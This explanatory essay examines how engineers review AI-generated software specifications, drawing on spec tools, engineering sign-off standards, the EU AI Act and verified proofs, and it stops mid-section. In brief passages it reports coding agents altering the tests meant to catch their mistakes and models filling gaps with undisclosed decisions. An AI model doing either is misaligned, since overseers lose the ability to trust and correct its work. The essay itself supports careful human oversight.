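# Human oversight of AI-generated software specifications that engineers only partly understand

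## What the engineer is asked to approve

A software specification is a statement of what a program must do. It can be prose, structured sentences, examples or formal logic, and it exists before the code or apart from it. Engineers have written specifications for decades. Customers signed them, programmers worked from them, and testers checked the product against them. AI systems now write many of them. A person describes a need in a few sentences, and a large language model (an AI system that produces text and code) expands the description into pages of requirements and design. An engineer then approves those pages, and a model builds the software from them. The engineer can often read every line but still not be able to say why the model wrote it that way.

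### One requirement in three forms

How much a specification leaves open depends partly on its form. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026), a research agenda from Microsoft Research, gives the example of a seemingly simple request to remove the duplicates from a list of integers.

| Form | The requirement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | Given a list of integers, remove duplicates. | Whether one copy of a repeated number stays or every copy goes |
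| Input-output example | [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] must give [1, 3, 4]. | Every other list |
| Logical condition | Every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input is in the result. | The order of the result, and whether a number may appear in it twice |

Given only the prose, a typical model writes code that keeps one copy of each number and returns [1, 2, 3, 4]. A user who wanted repeated numbers removed entirely would expect [1, 3, 4]. The example rules out the one-copy interpretation, but only for that one list. The logical condition, which programmers call a postcondition because it must hold when the program finishes, covers all lists. It still allows unintended results, since a program that returned [4, 3, 1] or [1, 1, 3, 4] would satisfy both halves of it.

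Most specifications that AI tools currently show engineers are written in prose or in sentences that follow a fixed pattern. In *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, a review of three tools, Böckeler (2025), an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, defines a spec as a structured, behaviour-oriented document in natural language that guides AI coding agents. Böckeler adds that some people now use the word loosely, for little more than a detailed prompt. A wider definition that includes tests and formulas suits the question of approval better, since an engineer may have to approve those too.

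### From a stated need to code

Practitioners call this way of working spec-driven development. *Spec-Driven Development* (Piskala, 2026), a guide for practitioners, illustrates its appeal with a request to add photo sharing to an app. A model given only that request has to guess the file formats, permissions, size limit and storage location. Under Piskala's specification, users can upload JPEG or PNG photos of up to 10 MB, the photos go into S3 (Amazon's file storage service), only the uploader can delete a photo, and the software shrinks each one to at most 1024 pixels. Piskala's example provides this detail before the model starts, but in the tools now on the market the model drafts much of it and the person's work shifts towards approving it.

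GitHub, the code-hosting company, publishes one of these tools, Spec Kit. It is a free set of commands for coding agents, which are programs that let a model write, run and edit code with some independence, and GitHub lists 30 integrations with such agents. The full sequence in GitHub's *Quick Start Guide* has nine commands, which the guide illustrates with an invented team-productivity app called Taskify. The person first sets ground rules for the project, such as requiring the app to validate all user input. They then describe what they need: five predefined users, three sample projects, task cards that move between columns, and no login in the first phase. The model writes a specification from this description, asks about whatever looks underspecified, and adds the answers. The person names the technology, and the model writes a plan. Another command generates a checklist on the quality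 of the requirements for the reviewer to tick off. The model then breaks the plan into tasks, checks the documents for conflicts with one another, writes the code, and finally compares the code with the documents to find gaps. A shorter path for small features skips the ground rules, the clarifying questions, the checklist and the check for conflicts between documents.

GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI*, which launched the toolkit, divides the work this way: "The AI generates the artifacts; you ensure they're right." The software stops for a person less often than that might suggest. The built-in automated cycle documented in GitHub's *Workflows* has two gates, points where work stops until a person approves the stage just finished. One gate follows the specification and the other follows the plan. There is no gate between the task list and the code, and the cycle omits the clarifying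 questions and the checklist. At the first gate, the engineer sees a one-line instruction to review the generated spec and can approve or reject it. Rejection ends the run. The cycle's definition does not name an approver, so whoever is running it can make the decision.

Teams can also remove the gates. The same documentation includes a sample file, "skip-plan-review", that replaces the second gate with an automatic step. A team can instead tie a gate to a stored setting, and a preset "approve" then lets the work continue with nobody present. An "approve" in a run's output therefore doesn't prove to a later reviewer that a person read the document.

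Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, has a simpler structure. Kiro's *Specs* describes each specification as three files, one each for requirements, design and tasks. In the standard flow, described in Kiro's *Requirements-First Workflow*, the model writes the requirements in a fixed pattern, such as "WHEN a user submits an email that already exists THE SYSTEM SHALL display" a given error. The engineer looks for missing scenarios and confirms that the requirements meet the need. The model writes the design only after that, and the engineer reviews its technical choices and feasibility before the model writes the tasks. According to Kiro's *Using specs for complex work*, someone who has read the design can send detailed feedback or just type "LGTM" ("looks good to me").

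Since May 2026 Kiro has also had a mode without approval gates. In the product team's announcement, *Specs just got faster (and smarter)*, Sharma justified the mode by saying that step-by-step approval "can feel like more process than the problem requires". The engineer answers a few questions at the start, and the model writes all three files in one pass. The engineer can then edit them but does not have to. Kiro's *Quick Spec*, which shares the mode's current name, still recommends the standard flow with explicit review for high-stakes systems, compliance-sensitive domains and unfamiliar territory. That advice is sensible, but the engineer has to decide whether a feature falls into one of these categories before the requirements exist.

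The amount of text is part of the problem. When Böckeler tried both tools in September 2025, Kiro turned one small bug into four user stories (short statements of who wants what, and why) with sixteen acceptance criteria, the conditions the software must meet for a story to count as done. Spec Kit produced so many repetitive files that Böckeler would rather have reviewed the code. Both products have changed since, but Quick Spec removes the approvals and still leaves the engineer with the same three documents.

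### Four things an engineer might follow

An engineer who claims to understand the AI's proposal could mean several things. Suppose a model, rather than a person, had written the photo-sharing specification, and consider only its 10 MB limit.

The model used arithmetic over billions of stored numbers to turn the prompt into the characters "10 MB" for the limit, and no engineer at an approval gate inspects that arithmetic.

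The model may produce a reasoning trace, which is the text it writes while working towards its answer. The trace might include a remark that many apps cap uploads at about this size. Some products display the trace, while others show a summary or nothing. How faithfully the trace reflects the model's computation is a separate research question.

The model may also produce a rationale, which is a justification for the finished specification. If the engineer asks why the limit is 10 MB, the model will probably answer that this limit balances image quality against storage costs. It can produce that answer whether or not storage costs influenced the number.

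The last item is the specification, under which users can upload photos of up to 10 MB. At the gate, the engineer is asked to approve this text, and the software is built from it.

An engineer can understand the specification completely without understanding the other three. The number 10 is easy to understand, but it might come from a clause in a storage contract, a habit common in the model's training data, or nothing in particular. Without knowing which, the engineer cannot tell whether 25 would do any harm. Defaults are harder to judge because they tend to sound reasonable. "Only the uploader can delete a photo" also means that no moderator can take down an unlawful picture, and the engineer cannot tell from the sentence whether somebody wanted that or nobody considered moderators. An omission leaves the engineer nothing to read. Piskala's specification has no rule on who may see the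 photos, and a reader who understands every line will still not notice that the rule is missing.

The tools' design makes unexplained choices of this kind normal. According to a documentation page on Mintlify, a hosting service for software manuals, Spec Kit's command for writing specifications lets the model mark at most three points as needing clarification, and the model makes informed guesses about most other details. The separate clarifying step can catch more if the engineer runs it. The command also tells the model to list its assumptions. This helps with guesses the model has flagged as guesses, but the list seldom gives the reasons for them.

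Kiro's developers acknowledge the same problem. Their technical post *Requirements analysis* (May 2026) says that a vague prompt leads to a vague specification, and then to "code full of undisclosed decisions made on your behalf". The post cites research by Yang and colleagues (2025), who found that models fill in whatever a prompt leaves out without saying so, and that prompts with such gaps are about twice as likely to give worse results after a change of model or wording. A default in a specification may therefore depend as much on the model version as on the project.

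### Clear, consistent and wrong

Intent is what the people who want the software mean it to do, whether or not anyone has written it down. Lahiri uses the term "intent gap" for the difference between what a user means and what a program does. The gap existed long before AI, since every programmer who worked from somebody else's document faced it.

An example in the Kiro post shows how the gap can survive careful editing. The software is a rental management platform, and the one-sentence need is that an owner wants to delete properties they no longer manage. The first draft had five acceptance criteria. Each looked fine alone, but one removed the record on deletion and another kept it for audit. Kiro's analysis resolved the contradiction by hiding the record from users and retaining it for administrators. It then worked backwards from a successful deletion to whatever might prevent one, and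 added three rules, one of which blocks the deletion of a property with active leases.

That rule is clear, testable and consistent with the other seven, but it may still be wrong. An owner who sells a building with tenants in place no longer manages it, but the new rule prevents the owner from removing it while the leases are running. The whole purpose of the feature was to let owners remove properties they no longer manage. Perhaps the company would want this restriction, so that somebody has to deal with the leases first. An engineer cannot find out by reading the document, however closely. Somebody has to ask the people who wanted the software, and the engineer approving the specification may not be one of them.

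Machines can check many things short of this. The Kiro team says that any specification, whatever its subject, should be testable, free of implementation detail, unambiguous, consistent and complete. Kiro's *Analyze Requirements*, an optional step before design, looks for failures to meet these standards and turns them into plain questions, such as whether "remove the record" means deleting the record or hiding it from users. The engineer can pick a suggested fix, type another answer or dismiss the question. The analysis also generates examples of behaviour that the requirements forbid. These could alert someone to the lease rule, but the analysis shows only the examples that a language model rates as surprising enough.

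The Kiro post and Lahiri's article both state, in the same words, that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". In software testing, an oracle is a source that gives the right answer. It therefore looks odd that Kiro lets an engineer have an AI critic choose the answers to the clarifying questions, since the critic can only use what people have already typed and guess at the rest of the intent.

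Calling the user an oracle probably overstates slightly how much they know about what they want. Someone who has never thought about leases on a sold building has no settled intent for the specification to match, and may form one in response to the question. The owner, the tenants and the auditors may also want different things. In either case, approving a rule means deciding what it should be, so the approver needs the authority to decide as well as the ability to read the rule.

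### Two questions that sound alike

Evidence that code meets its specification is not evidence that the specification is right. Lahiri reserves the word verification for checking that the code does what the specification requires. Tests do this for a finite number of inputs, runtime checks do it each time the program runs, and a mathematical proof does it for every possible input. All three methods take the specification as given. A programmer could give a sound proof that the rental platform refuses every deletion with an active lease, and the sold building would still stay on the owner's list.

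The labels in use are confusing. Piskala calls the last phase of the process "validate" and defines it as finding out whether the code meets the spec, which Lahiri would call verification. Systems engineers traditionally reserve "validation" for checking whether what was specified is what people need. Spec Kit's closing command likewise compares the code with the specification, the plan and the tasks, so engineers can't tell from a report that they agree whether the specification was any good.

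An engineer who approves a specification vouches that it is right, and the discussion from here on is about whether it is. Code that departs from its specification is also a real problem. Böckeler watched an agent in Spec Kit mistake notes on existing classes (units of program code) for a new specification and duplicate the classes. But engineers have tests and proof tools for faults of that kind.

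The engineer's approval matters more than it used to because no one may check the work again. Lahiri describes programmers becoming supervisors rather than authors and, in what the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy named "vibe coding", accepting code with little or no review. A programmer writing the deletion feature by hand would eventually have reached the case of the active lease and could have asked what to do. A model chooses a behavior based on patterns in its training data and continues without asking.

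Piskala notes that car makers already routinely generate certified control software from graphical models, and nobody edits the result by hand. Those generators have earned trust in a narrow domain. The company Tessl is trying something similar for general software, and its generated files carry a warning not to edit them. Böckeler ran Tessl's tool several times on the same specification and got different code.

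Neither Lahiri nor the Kiro team measures how much AI-written code goes unread, and in GitHub's guide the finished work still goes to review. But code review gives limited protection here. A reviewer who compares the rental platform's code with its approved specification will find a rule about active leases in both and approve the code.

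## What "reviewed" can mean

Suppose two engineers receive the rental platform's specification, including the rule that blocks deleting a property with active leases. One reads it through and finds nothing odd. The other puts it aside, lists reasons an owner might stop managing a building, and only then compares the list with the rules. Spec Kit's gate would record the same "approve" from both, and both could honestly say they had reviewed the document. Their colleagues could not tell from the record that only the second engineer was likely to think of the sold building.

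Engineers who design bridges and water systems have had to define "reviewed" more carefully, because a signature can make them legally responsible for a structure. Their definitions don't apply exactly to software, but they distinguish several activities that software teams tend to call "review".

### Five levels of review

| Level | What the reviewer does | What it can catch | What others may then believe |
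|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Reads the specification through, with no set method | Confusing sentences, obvious contradictions, and anything that clashes with what the reviewer happens to know | This person saw the text and did not object |
| Checking against a list of faults | Looks for each fault on a written list, such as vague terms or missing permissions | Faults of the kinds on the list | The reviewer looked for these kinds of fault |
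| Trying chosen cases | Picks situations and works out what the specification requires in each | Wrong or missing behaviour in those situations | The specification gives acceptable results in these cases |
| Deriving the critical parts | Works out the most important rules or numbers from the original needs, then compares them with the specification | Plausible errors and omissions in those parts | Two separate attempts agree on these parts |
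| Deriving the whole design | Does the same for the entire specification | Plausible errors anywhere, and a poor choice of overall approach | Two separate attempts agree throughout, or someone has explained each difference |

Reading, checklists and chosen cases are forms of checking, in which the reviewer looks for faults in a finished specification without working out the design. In independent derivation, the reviewer instead starts from the original needs, works out the design or its critical results without using the author's working, and then compares the two versions.

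Someone who only reads the lease rule will probably accept it, because it is clear and sounds prudent. A reader who used to sell apartment buildings might question it, so the value of a reading depends heavily on the reader.

A checklist makes the result of a review depend less on the reader. For the photo-sharing specification, an entry such as "Who may see each kind of data?" would reveal that a rule on viewing photos is missing. But a checklist covers only the faults its author thought of. For example, the faulty lease rule would meet Kiro's standards for a good specification.

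A reviewer can catch a faulty rule by testing the specification against a case of their own. Suppose the specification forbids deleting a property with an active lease. The reviewer imagines an owner who has sold a building with tenants in place, follows the rules, and finds that the platform won't let the owner delete the property. This works only if the reviewer thinks of that owner and decides what should happen before looking at what the specification prescribes. A reviewer who takes cases from the specification itself will try a property with an active lease, see that the platform refuses to delete it, and mark the result correct because the rule requires it.

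Derivation leads to the case of the sold building more directly. The reviewer starts from the one-sentence need, that an owner wants to delete properties they no longer manage, and lists how that can happen. The owner may have sold the building, lost the management contract or entered the property twice by mistake. After a sale, the tenants usually stay and their leases continue under the buyer, so the former owner needs to delete the property while the leases are still running. The reviewer then reads the specification and finds that it doesn't allow this.

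A reviewer who derived the whole design from scratch could go further, and might decide that the platform needs a way to transfer a property to its new owner, and that deletion is the wrong feature for a sale. This takes roughly as long as writing the specification by hand, so it uses up most of the time the AI saved. Two competent designs will also differ in many harmless ways, and somebody has to separate those differences from the errors.

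Even a full derivation can't correct a mistake in the stated need. If owners wanted to hide old properties from a dashboard but somebody wrote "delete", the model and the reviewer will both design a deletion feature, and their designs will agree.

### Signing for a design and checking it

In the United States, an engineer licensed by a state board seals a document to take responsibility for it. The National Society of Professional Engineers, a membership body, holds that this engineer must be in "responsible charge" of the work. That means taking an active part from conception to completion, and either making the engineering decisions or supervising the people who make them. Under this definition, an engineer who only reviews documents after someone else has prepared them is not in responsible charge.

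The levels in the table describe how hard somebody looked for mistakes, while responsible charge depends on who made the decisions, such as the decision that active leases should block a deletion. Even an engineer who independently derived the whole design after the AI had finished, and so knew it very well and could find many faults, would still have had no part in those decisions.

Spec-driven tools allow very different degrees of involvement. An engineer who works through Spec Kit's full sequence arguably takes an active part in the design. That is much harder to argue for one who uses Kiro's Quick Spec mode, and a manager who first joins at the approval gate and types "LGTM" takes no active part.

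Few software engineers hold a licence, so these rules apply to few of the people who approve AI-written specifications. NSPE wants licensure standards to apply to anyone who designs or oversees AI systems that directly affect public safety, but this policy position has no legal force.

### A ruling on two AI drafts

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review applied responsible charge to AI in Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. The case concerns a licensed environmental engineer who reviewed two AI-generated drafts, one much more carefully than the other.

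A client had hired the engineer to write a report on a groundwater contaminant, including an analysis of monitoring data from a site the engineer had observed for over a year. The client also wanted plans and specifications for changes to the groundwater infrastructure at the site. The engineer was strong technically but less confident as a writer, and the mentor who used to review the drafts had recently retired. The engineer used AI for both jobs. The drafting tool for the plans was new to the market, and the engineer had never used it.

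For the report, the engineer gathered the client's information, refined the draft over a few prompts, and checked the key facts against journal articles. The engineer also searched for the wording online, in case the model had copied it. The engineer gave the plans only a cursory review and made a few adjustments to suit the site. The client thought the report read as if two people had written it but found it otherwise satisfactory. In the plans, the client found misaligned dimensions and missing key safety features that local regulations required.

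The board accepted the engineer's review of the report. It compared the engineer's cross-checking to a supervisor's review of an intern's draft, and held that the report had stayed under the engineer's direction and control. It did criticise the engineer for putting the client's information into an open AI tool without permission and for leaving necessary technical citations out of the report. The board held that using AI for the plans was not unethical in itself, but that the engineer acted unethically by failing to keep responsible charge of the tool and its output before sealing the plans and sending them to the client.

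In terms of the five levels, the report was checked against something close to a short list (facts, originality, wording), while the plans were just read. The missing safety features are a typical result of that difference. Checking the plans against a list of what the local regulations required would probably have exposed the omissions, which are easy to overlook when reading because a page can look fine with a feature missing.

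This ruling is less strict than the definition it relies on. Read literally, responsible charge might have required more than reviewing a report after a model had drafted it. The board seems to have found the engineer's role sufficient because the engineer knew the site, collected the material, steered the draft and then verified it. An engineer can apparently be in responsible charge of a document without having written it. Returning to the intern, the board said this requires the engineer to set guidelines and constraints for the solution, consider and challenge what comes back, and understand the result before accepting it.

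The board also treated the faults in the plans as a sign that the review had been insufficient. That was fair in this case, but the same quick look would have been just as inadequate if the tool had made no mistakes. A team that judges its reviews only by the faults that turn up later will count some inadequate reviews as adequate.

### How bridge engineers keep a check independent

British highway engineers have a more demanding procedure. National Highways' *Technical approval of highway structures* (2025), known by its code CG 300, applies to bridges, tunnels, large sign gantries and similar structures on motorways and trunk roads. (The rules described here are those of version 0.2.1, from February 2025. National Highways had replaced it by April 2026, so anyone designing a real bridge needs the newer text.)

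National Highways traces the procedure to the early 1970s, when structures failed during construction at Yarra in Australia, Milford Haven in Wales, Koblenz in Germany and over the Danube in Austria. After the Merrison Report on these failures, the British transport ministry continued to examine the criteria and methods behind each design. It did not examine the computations, but required a certificate that somebody had checked them independently.

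Under CG 300, for all but the simplest structures, the designer first writes down the criteria and methods the design will be based on. The checker and the approving authority both sign this document, the "approval in principle". The designer then produces the detailed design, and the checker analyses it with separate analytical models. The two may compare results along the way, but they may not exchange calculation sheets or similar work. They need not use the same method, and each is responsible for the computer programs they use. If they cannot settle a disagreement, the authority has to resolve it.

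The ban on exchanging calculations is the part most worth copying, because a checker who follows the designer's calculation line by line can easily make the same mistake. Similarly, the reviewer of an AI-written specification could derive the critical rules before reading the model's rationale or reasoning trace. Asking the same model to write the specification again would be a poor substitute, since the second draft is likely to repeat the first draft's mistakes.

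CG 300 calls this work checking, but much of it is independent derivation, although the checker does not design a second bridge. The type of bridge and the loads it must carry come from the approval in principle, so the designer and the checker can both be wrong about them. The standard reduces this risk by having the checker agree to the criteria before detailed design starts, and by requiring a report if the checker later thinks the criteria should change. A software reviewer who accepted the lease rule as a fixed starting point would lack this protection and could confirm only what follows from the rule.

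Calculations are not part of the submission to the approving authority, which will not review them even if the designer sends them. After the authority agrees, the designer and the checker are still responsible for the arithmetic and for transferring the results correctly to the drawings. A manager who approves a specification based on an engineer's review is in much the same position, because the manager's approval does not include a second check of the details.

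NSPE and CG 300 also differ on how involved an engineer should be in the design. NSPE expects the engineer who seals a design to have been involved throughout, while under CG 300 the checker should have stayed away from the designer's working. An engineer who has guided the model through six drafts is well placed to take responsibility for the specification but not to check it independently. When a fault could do serious harm, the team needs a different person for each role.

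Aviation has a comparable rule. DO-178C, the standard that regulators accept for aircraft software, sorts software by how bad the effects of a failure would be. At the two most critical levels, someone other than the author, or a tool that does an equivalent job, must verify that the software's requirements meet those of the larger system. Unlike under CG 300, the reviewer may see the author's analysis.

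### Whether EU law requires the review

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, titled "Human oversight", will seldom apply to an engineer approving a specification because it covers only high-risk AI systems (European Commission, *Article 14*). It requires developers to build those systems so that people can oversee them during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, override it and stop it.

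*High-risk AI systems*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes two ways an AI system can count as high-risk. The system may be a product, or a safety component of a product, for which listed EU laws require an outside assessment before sale. Or it may serve one of the purposes specified for eight sensitive areas, such as education or critical infrastructure. The examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include software that scores exams, sorts CVs or decides who gets a loan. A general tool for drafting software specifications fits none of these descriptions.

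The article can still affect what a specification has to contain. The European Commission gives the example of an AI system that controls fire alarms in cloud computing centres, which would be high-risk because of its direct safety function. If the specification for such a system includes no way for a person to override it, the reviewer should treat the omission as a fault, whether or not a model drafted the specification. *Article 14* applies from 2 December 2027 to systems in the sensitive areas and from 2 August 2028 to those that come under product law.

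One paragraph does require something like independent review. Before anyone acts on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must verify it separately. Lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. The rule concerns individual matches, and no similar rule covers the specifications of ordinary software.

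### Work the engineer could not do alone

The strictest rule comes from a state licensing board, the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) require a licensed engineer who uses AI to "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". The engineer should supervise both the work in progress and the final product, be able to answer questions about the decisions in it, and keep records of the calculations, inputs and outputs. The board also says engineers should not use AI on projects where they lack established competence.

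Together, these provisions bar engineers from using AI for work they could not do themselves. They are somewhat milder than they sound, because engineers must be able to reproduce the output but don't have to do so every time. Engineers can also still use ordinary engineering software, since the condition excludes only AI programs.

One objection is that judging work can be far easier than producing it. A head teacher who could never construct a timetable for sixty classes can still confirm that no teacher has to be in two rooms at once. If engineers may use AI only where they could have managed without it, they lose its help where they would gain the most. That condition is also hard to meet in software, because a specification for an online shop may involve payment security, tax and accessibility, and hardly anyone could reproduce all three parts, with or without AI.

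The NSPE ethics board's reasoning in Case 24-2 contains a reply to this objection, although the board was not addressing it. The board cites an earlier ruling, Case 98-3, about an engineer who received an advertisement for a CD-ROM that promised to make designing any construction project as easy as clicking a mouse, "no matter your design experience". The engineer bought it and began offering facilities design and construction services despite having no experience in that field. The board found this unethical and warned that technology must not replace engineering judgement. The comparison with interns supports the same reply, since a supervisor can challenge an intern's solution only by knowing what a good one looks like.

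On this view, someone who could not have done the work does not know what it should contain. The head teacher can check the timetable because the conditions it must meet fit on a short list. Nobody has a complete list of conditions for a good specification, and an engineer who has never dealt with tenants is unlikely to notice what the rental platform's rules leave out.

This is a strong argument for competence in the subject but a weaker one for being able to reproduce every output. Case 24-2 itself shows that competence alone is not enough. The board stated that the engineer was not incompetent, yet the faulty plans still went to the client under the engineer's seal. A more careful review would have helped more in that case than a stricter rule about who may use the tool.

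The North Carolina rule seems right for the parts of a software specification where a plausible mistake could do serious harm, and too strict for the rest. A team can meet the rule collectively if a payments specialist derives the payment rules and a tax specialist derives the tax rules. Which parts have to meet it depends on what the engineer needs to understand.

### Choosing a level

Most teams lack the resources to derive every specification independently, and few specifications need it. CG 300 handles the same problem by assigning each structure to a category that determines how independent the checker must be of the designer.

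| Category | Typical structure | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A single span of less than 5 m that follows every standard | Another engineer, who may belong to the design team |
| 1 | A single span of at least 5 m but under 20 m that follows every standard | Another engineer, who may belong to the design team |
| 2 | Anything that fits none of the other categories | A separate team, which may belong to the same organisation |
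| 3 | A span of more than 50 m, a novel design, or critical elements that are hidden or hard to inspect | A team from a separate organisation, with the authority's agreement |

The boundaries between categories are flexible. National Highways expects each decision to consider the consequences of failure, the complexity of the design and the costs over the structure's life. A short bridge with an unconventional design, for example, goes into category 3 despite its size. If the designer of a small, standard structure later wants to depart from a standard, the authority reconsiders the category and will typically raise it to 2. The ban on exchanging calculations applies in all four categories.

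A software team can use the same two considerations, consequence and novelty, to decide how to review a specification. For a familiar feature that is easy to undo, such as the order of columns on Taskify's boards, a reading and a short list of faults are enough. The rule on who may delete photos is worth checking against some chosen cases, since a mistake there would upset people even if the team has built many similar features. If a mistake could lose money, expose private data, permanently destroy records or injure someone, a person who did not guide the model should derive the relevant rules. A system that is both dangerous and new to the team is rare, but it may justify having someone, preferably an outsider, derive the whole design.

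Software also has a counterpart to the category for hidden elements. If a payment page fails, customers complain within the hour, but a nightly job that deletes the wrong audit records might run for months before anybody looks for them. Faults that would go unnoticed need a higher level of review than their immediate damage suggests.

A specification should count as novel if its subject is new to the team. A model can write a fluent specification for an insulin pump even if no one on the team has worked on one, so fluency is not a reason to lower the level of review.

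Who makes the choice also matters. The designer of a bridge proposes the category, but the authority has to agree to it. In Kiro, the engineer who wants the feature also chooses between the standard flow and the mode without approvals, and a deadline can easily influence that choice. A second person should agree to the level before the model starts writing, and both should reconsider it if the draft contains something unexpected, such as the lease rule.

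## Which parts of the specification the engineer has to understand

Choosing a level of review doesn't settle what happens when an engineer studies a clause closely and still can't follow it. The full specification for the rental platform might contain a formula for matching misspelt addresses, a legal limit on keeping tenants' records and a technique for merging two people's edits, and few engineers know all three subjects. If engineers could approve only what they fully understood, hardly any large specification would pass. Programmers have argued for decades about how much of a design a person can safely leave to others.

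### Naur's case for understanding

Peter Naur's *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) makes the classic case for understanding. Naur held that the main product of programming is a "theory" in the programmers' heads, rather than the program text. By this he meant knowledge of how the program deals with some part of the world. Programmers who have the theory can say what each piece of the program corresponds to in the world, explain why it is the way it is, and work out how best to change it when the world changes. Naur thought documents could not carry all of this, because the theory depends on seeing that one situation resembles another, and nobody can write down complete criteria for that, any more than for recognising a face. He counted specifications among the secondary products of programming, and later wrote in *Communications of the ACM* that the claimed advantages of formal specifications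 as a tool for programmers were unjustified.

Much of the evidence is an account of two teams. Group A had written a compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into instructions a machine can run. Group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language, and received the annotated code, long written discussions of the design and personal advice from group A. In several major cases, B proposed additions that ignored facilities the compiler already had, even though the documents discussed those facilities at length. The additions would have destroyed the compiler's simplicity. Group A's members saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over B's compiler without A's help, and after about ten years their additions had made the original structure useless.

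B's proposals might well have passed every test. Naur points out that programmers can usually make a change in many ways that all behave correctly, and that only someone with the theory can tell which ones fit the design. An engineer who approves clauses because the results work could therefore make later changes steadily harder.

Naur went further and said that rebuilding a theory from documents alone was "strictly impossible", which a few teams' experience can't establish. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) partly agrees with him, accepting that on his view people alone must carry the theory because a model does not learn while a programmer works with it. But the paper defends well-composed prose as a highly effective way to convey the theory. Monperrus (2026), in *Knowledge as Code*, likewise treats knowledge as something that can exist outside any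 one person's mind, and thinks code carries it especially well because a machine can check code by running it. If both papers are right, a specification that included its reasons could give an approver much of the understanding that Naur thought only colleagues could pass on. Still, group B missed the point despite having plenty of written explanation, so an approver should be wary of feeling that they have grasped a design after reading about it.

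### The control that AI removed

Programmers once had to acquire some of this theory. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026), the software engineering professor Diomidis Spinellis observes that anyone changing unfamiliar code without AI has to understand it first, because otherwise they will probably fail. Spinellis calls this a "built-in control gate". An AI agent can write a change that passes all the automated tests, and a reviewer can then accept it without understanding it or seeing anything go wrong.

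The only remaining check on errors is the reviewer's sense of having understood, and Spinellis doubts that it can stop them. People tend to greatly overestimate how much they know about how a sewing machine or a photocopier works, a bias psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Fluent AI output makes the problem worse because it looks right even when it is faulty. Spinellis concludes that programmers need to understand a system better when they work with AI than when they work without it.

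Spinellis draws mostly on studies of other subjects, but *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tests something close to the claim. Coding agents helped participants complete a first programming task, but harmed their understanding of the code and did not prepare them to extend it without an agent. Participants who pasted in prompts or accepted edits automatically tended to understand less. Participants reported some of this loss themselves, but still preferred the agents because they were quick and easy.

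Writing a specification by hand was a similar but weaker control. An engineer who types a rule about active leases has to think about leases at least briefly, but can approve a generated rule without thinking about them at all.

### Why nobody reads compiler output

Programmers nevertheless rely every day on compiler output that they never read. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly notes that for decades only a few specialists have needed to inspect this output. It argues that AI-written code can be treated the same way, with people deciding what the software should do and verifying that it does. Monperrus (2026), in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, reports an experiment that supports this. An existing agent wrote a new coding agent from a 926-word specification, and the new agent then correctly implemented the same specification from scratch. Monperrus concludes that a team should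 keep and improve the specification, because a model can regenerate the code at any time.

People came to trust compilers slowly. Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, trace the safeguards that researchers developed after the FORTRAN compiler of 1957, including mathematical proofs that a compiler is correct, standard test suites, checks on individual translations, and random programs that testers run through several compilers to see whether the results differ. Unlike compilers, they add, coding agents guess at unstated intent, act on systems whose state changes, and may alter the tests that should catch their mistakes.

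A more basic limit of the compiler comparison is that it gives an engineer at an approval gate no reason to skip the specification. Programmers have normally written, or at least read, the text they give a compiler, and in spec-driven development that text is the specification. The comparison therefore supports leaving only the code unread. It doesn't hold if the stated need is treated as the input and the specification as the output, because the definition of a programming language determines what counts as a correct translation of a program, while nothing similar determines which eight rules follow from one sentence about owners who want to delete properties they no longer manage.

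### A proof that nobody has read

Mathematics gives a better example of justified trust without understanding. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Proofs in Lean can build on Mathlib, a shared library with over 100,000 definitions.

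On 20 November 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859. It states that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The proof has 17 million lines. Alpöge published no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

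The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day later. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that experts had vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. The variety mattered because AI models had become very good at finding bugs in such checkers during 2026 (Breitner, *Riemann con leche*, 2026). Breitner had written one of two checkers that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

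A mathematician who wants to use the result therefore needs to understand only the statement and the definitions behind it. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician writing in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), believes theorems verified in Lean but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". That fairly describes what the reader personally knows, but it is a weak reason not to rely on the theorem, since no human could check 250,000 pages as dependably as the checkers did.

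Somebody still has to understand the statement being proved. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. It says that for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because 0 is a natural number in Lean, and a, b and c can all be 0. Statements can also be long. The company Axiom's formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, which are the exceptional cases in the classification.

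### Where the comparison with proofs fails

An engineer who approves a specification is doing what the experts did when they checked Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. When the mathematician skips the 17 million lines of proof, that is more like skipping the code.

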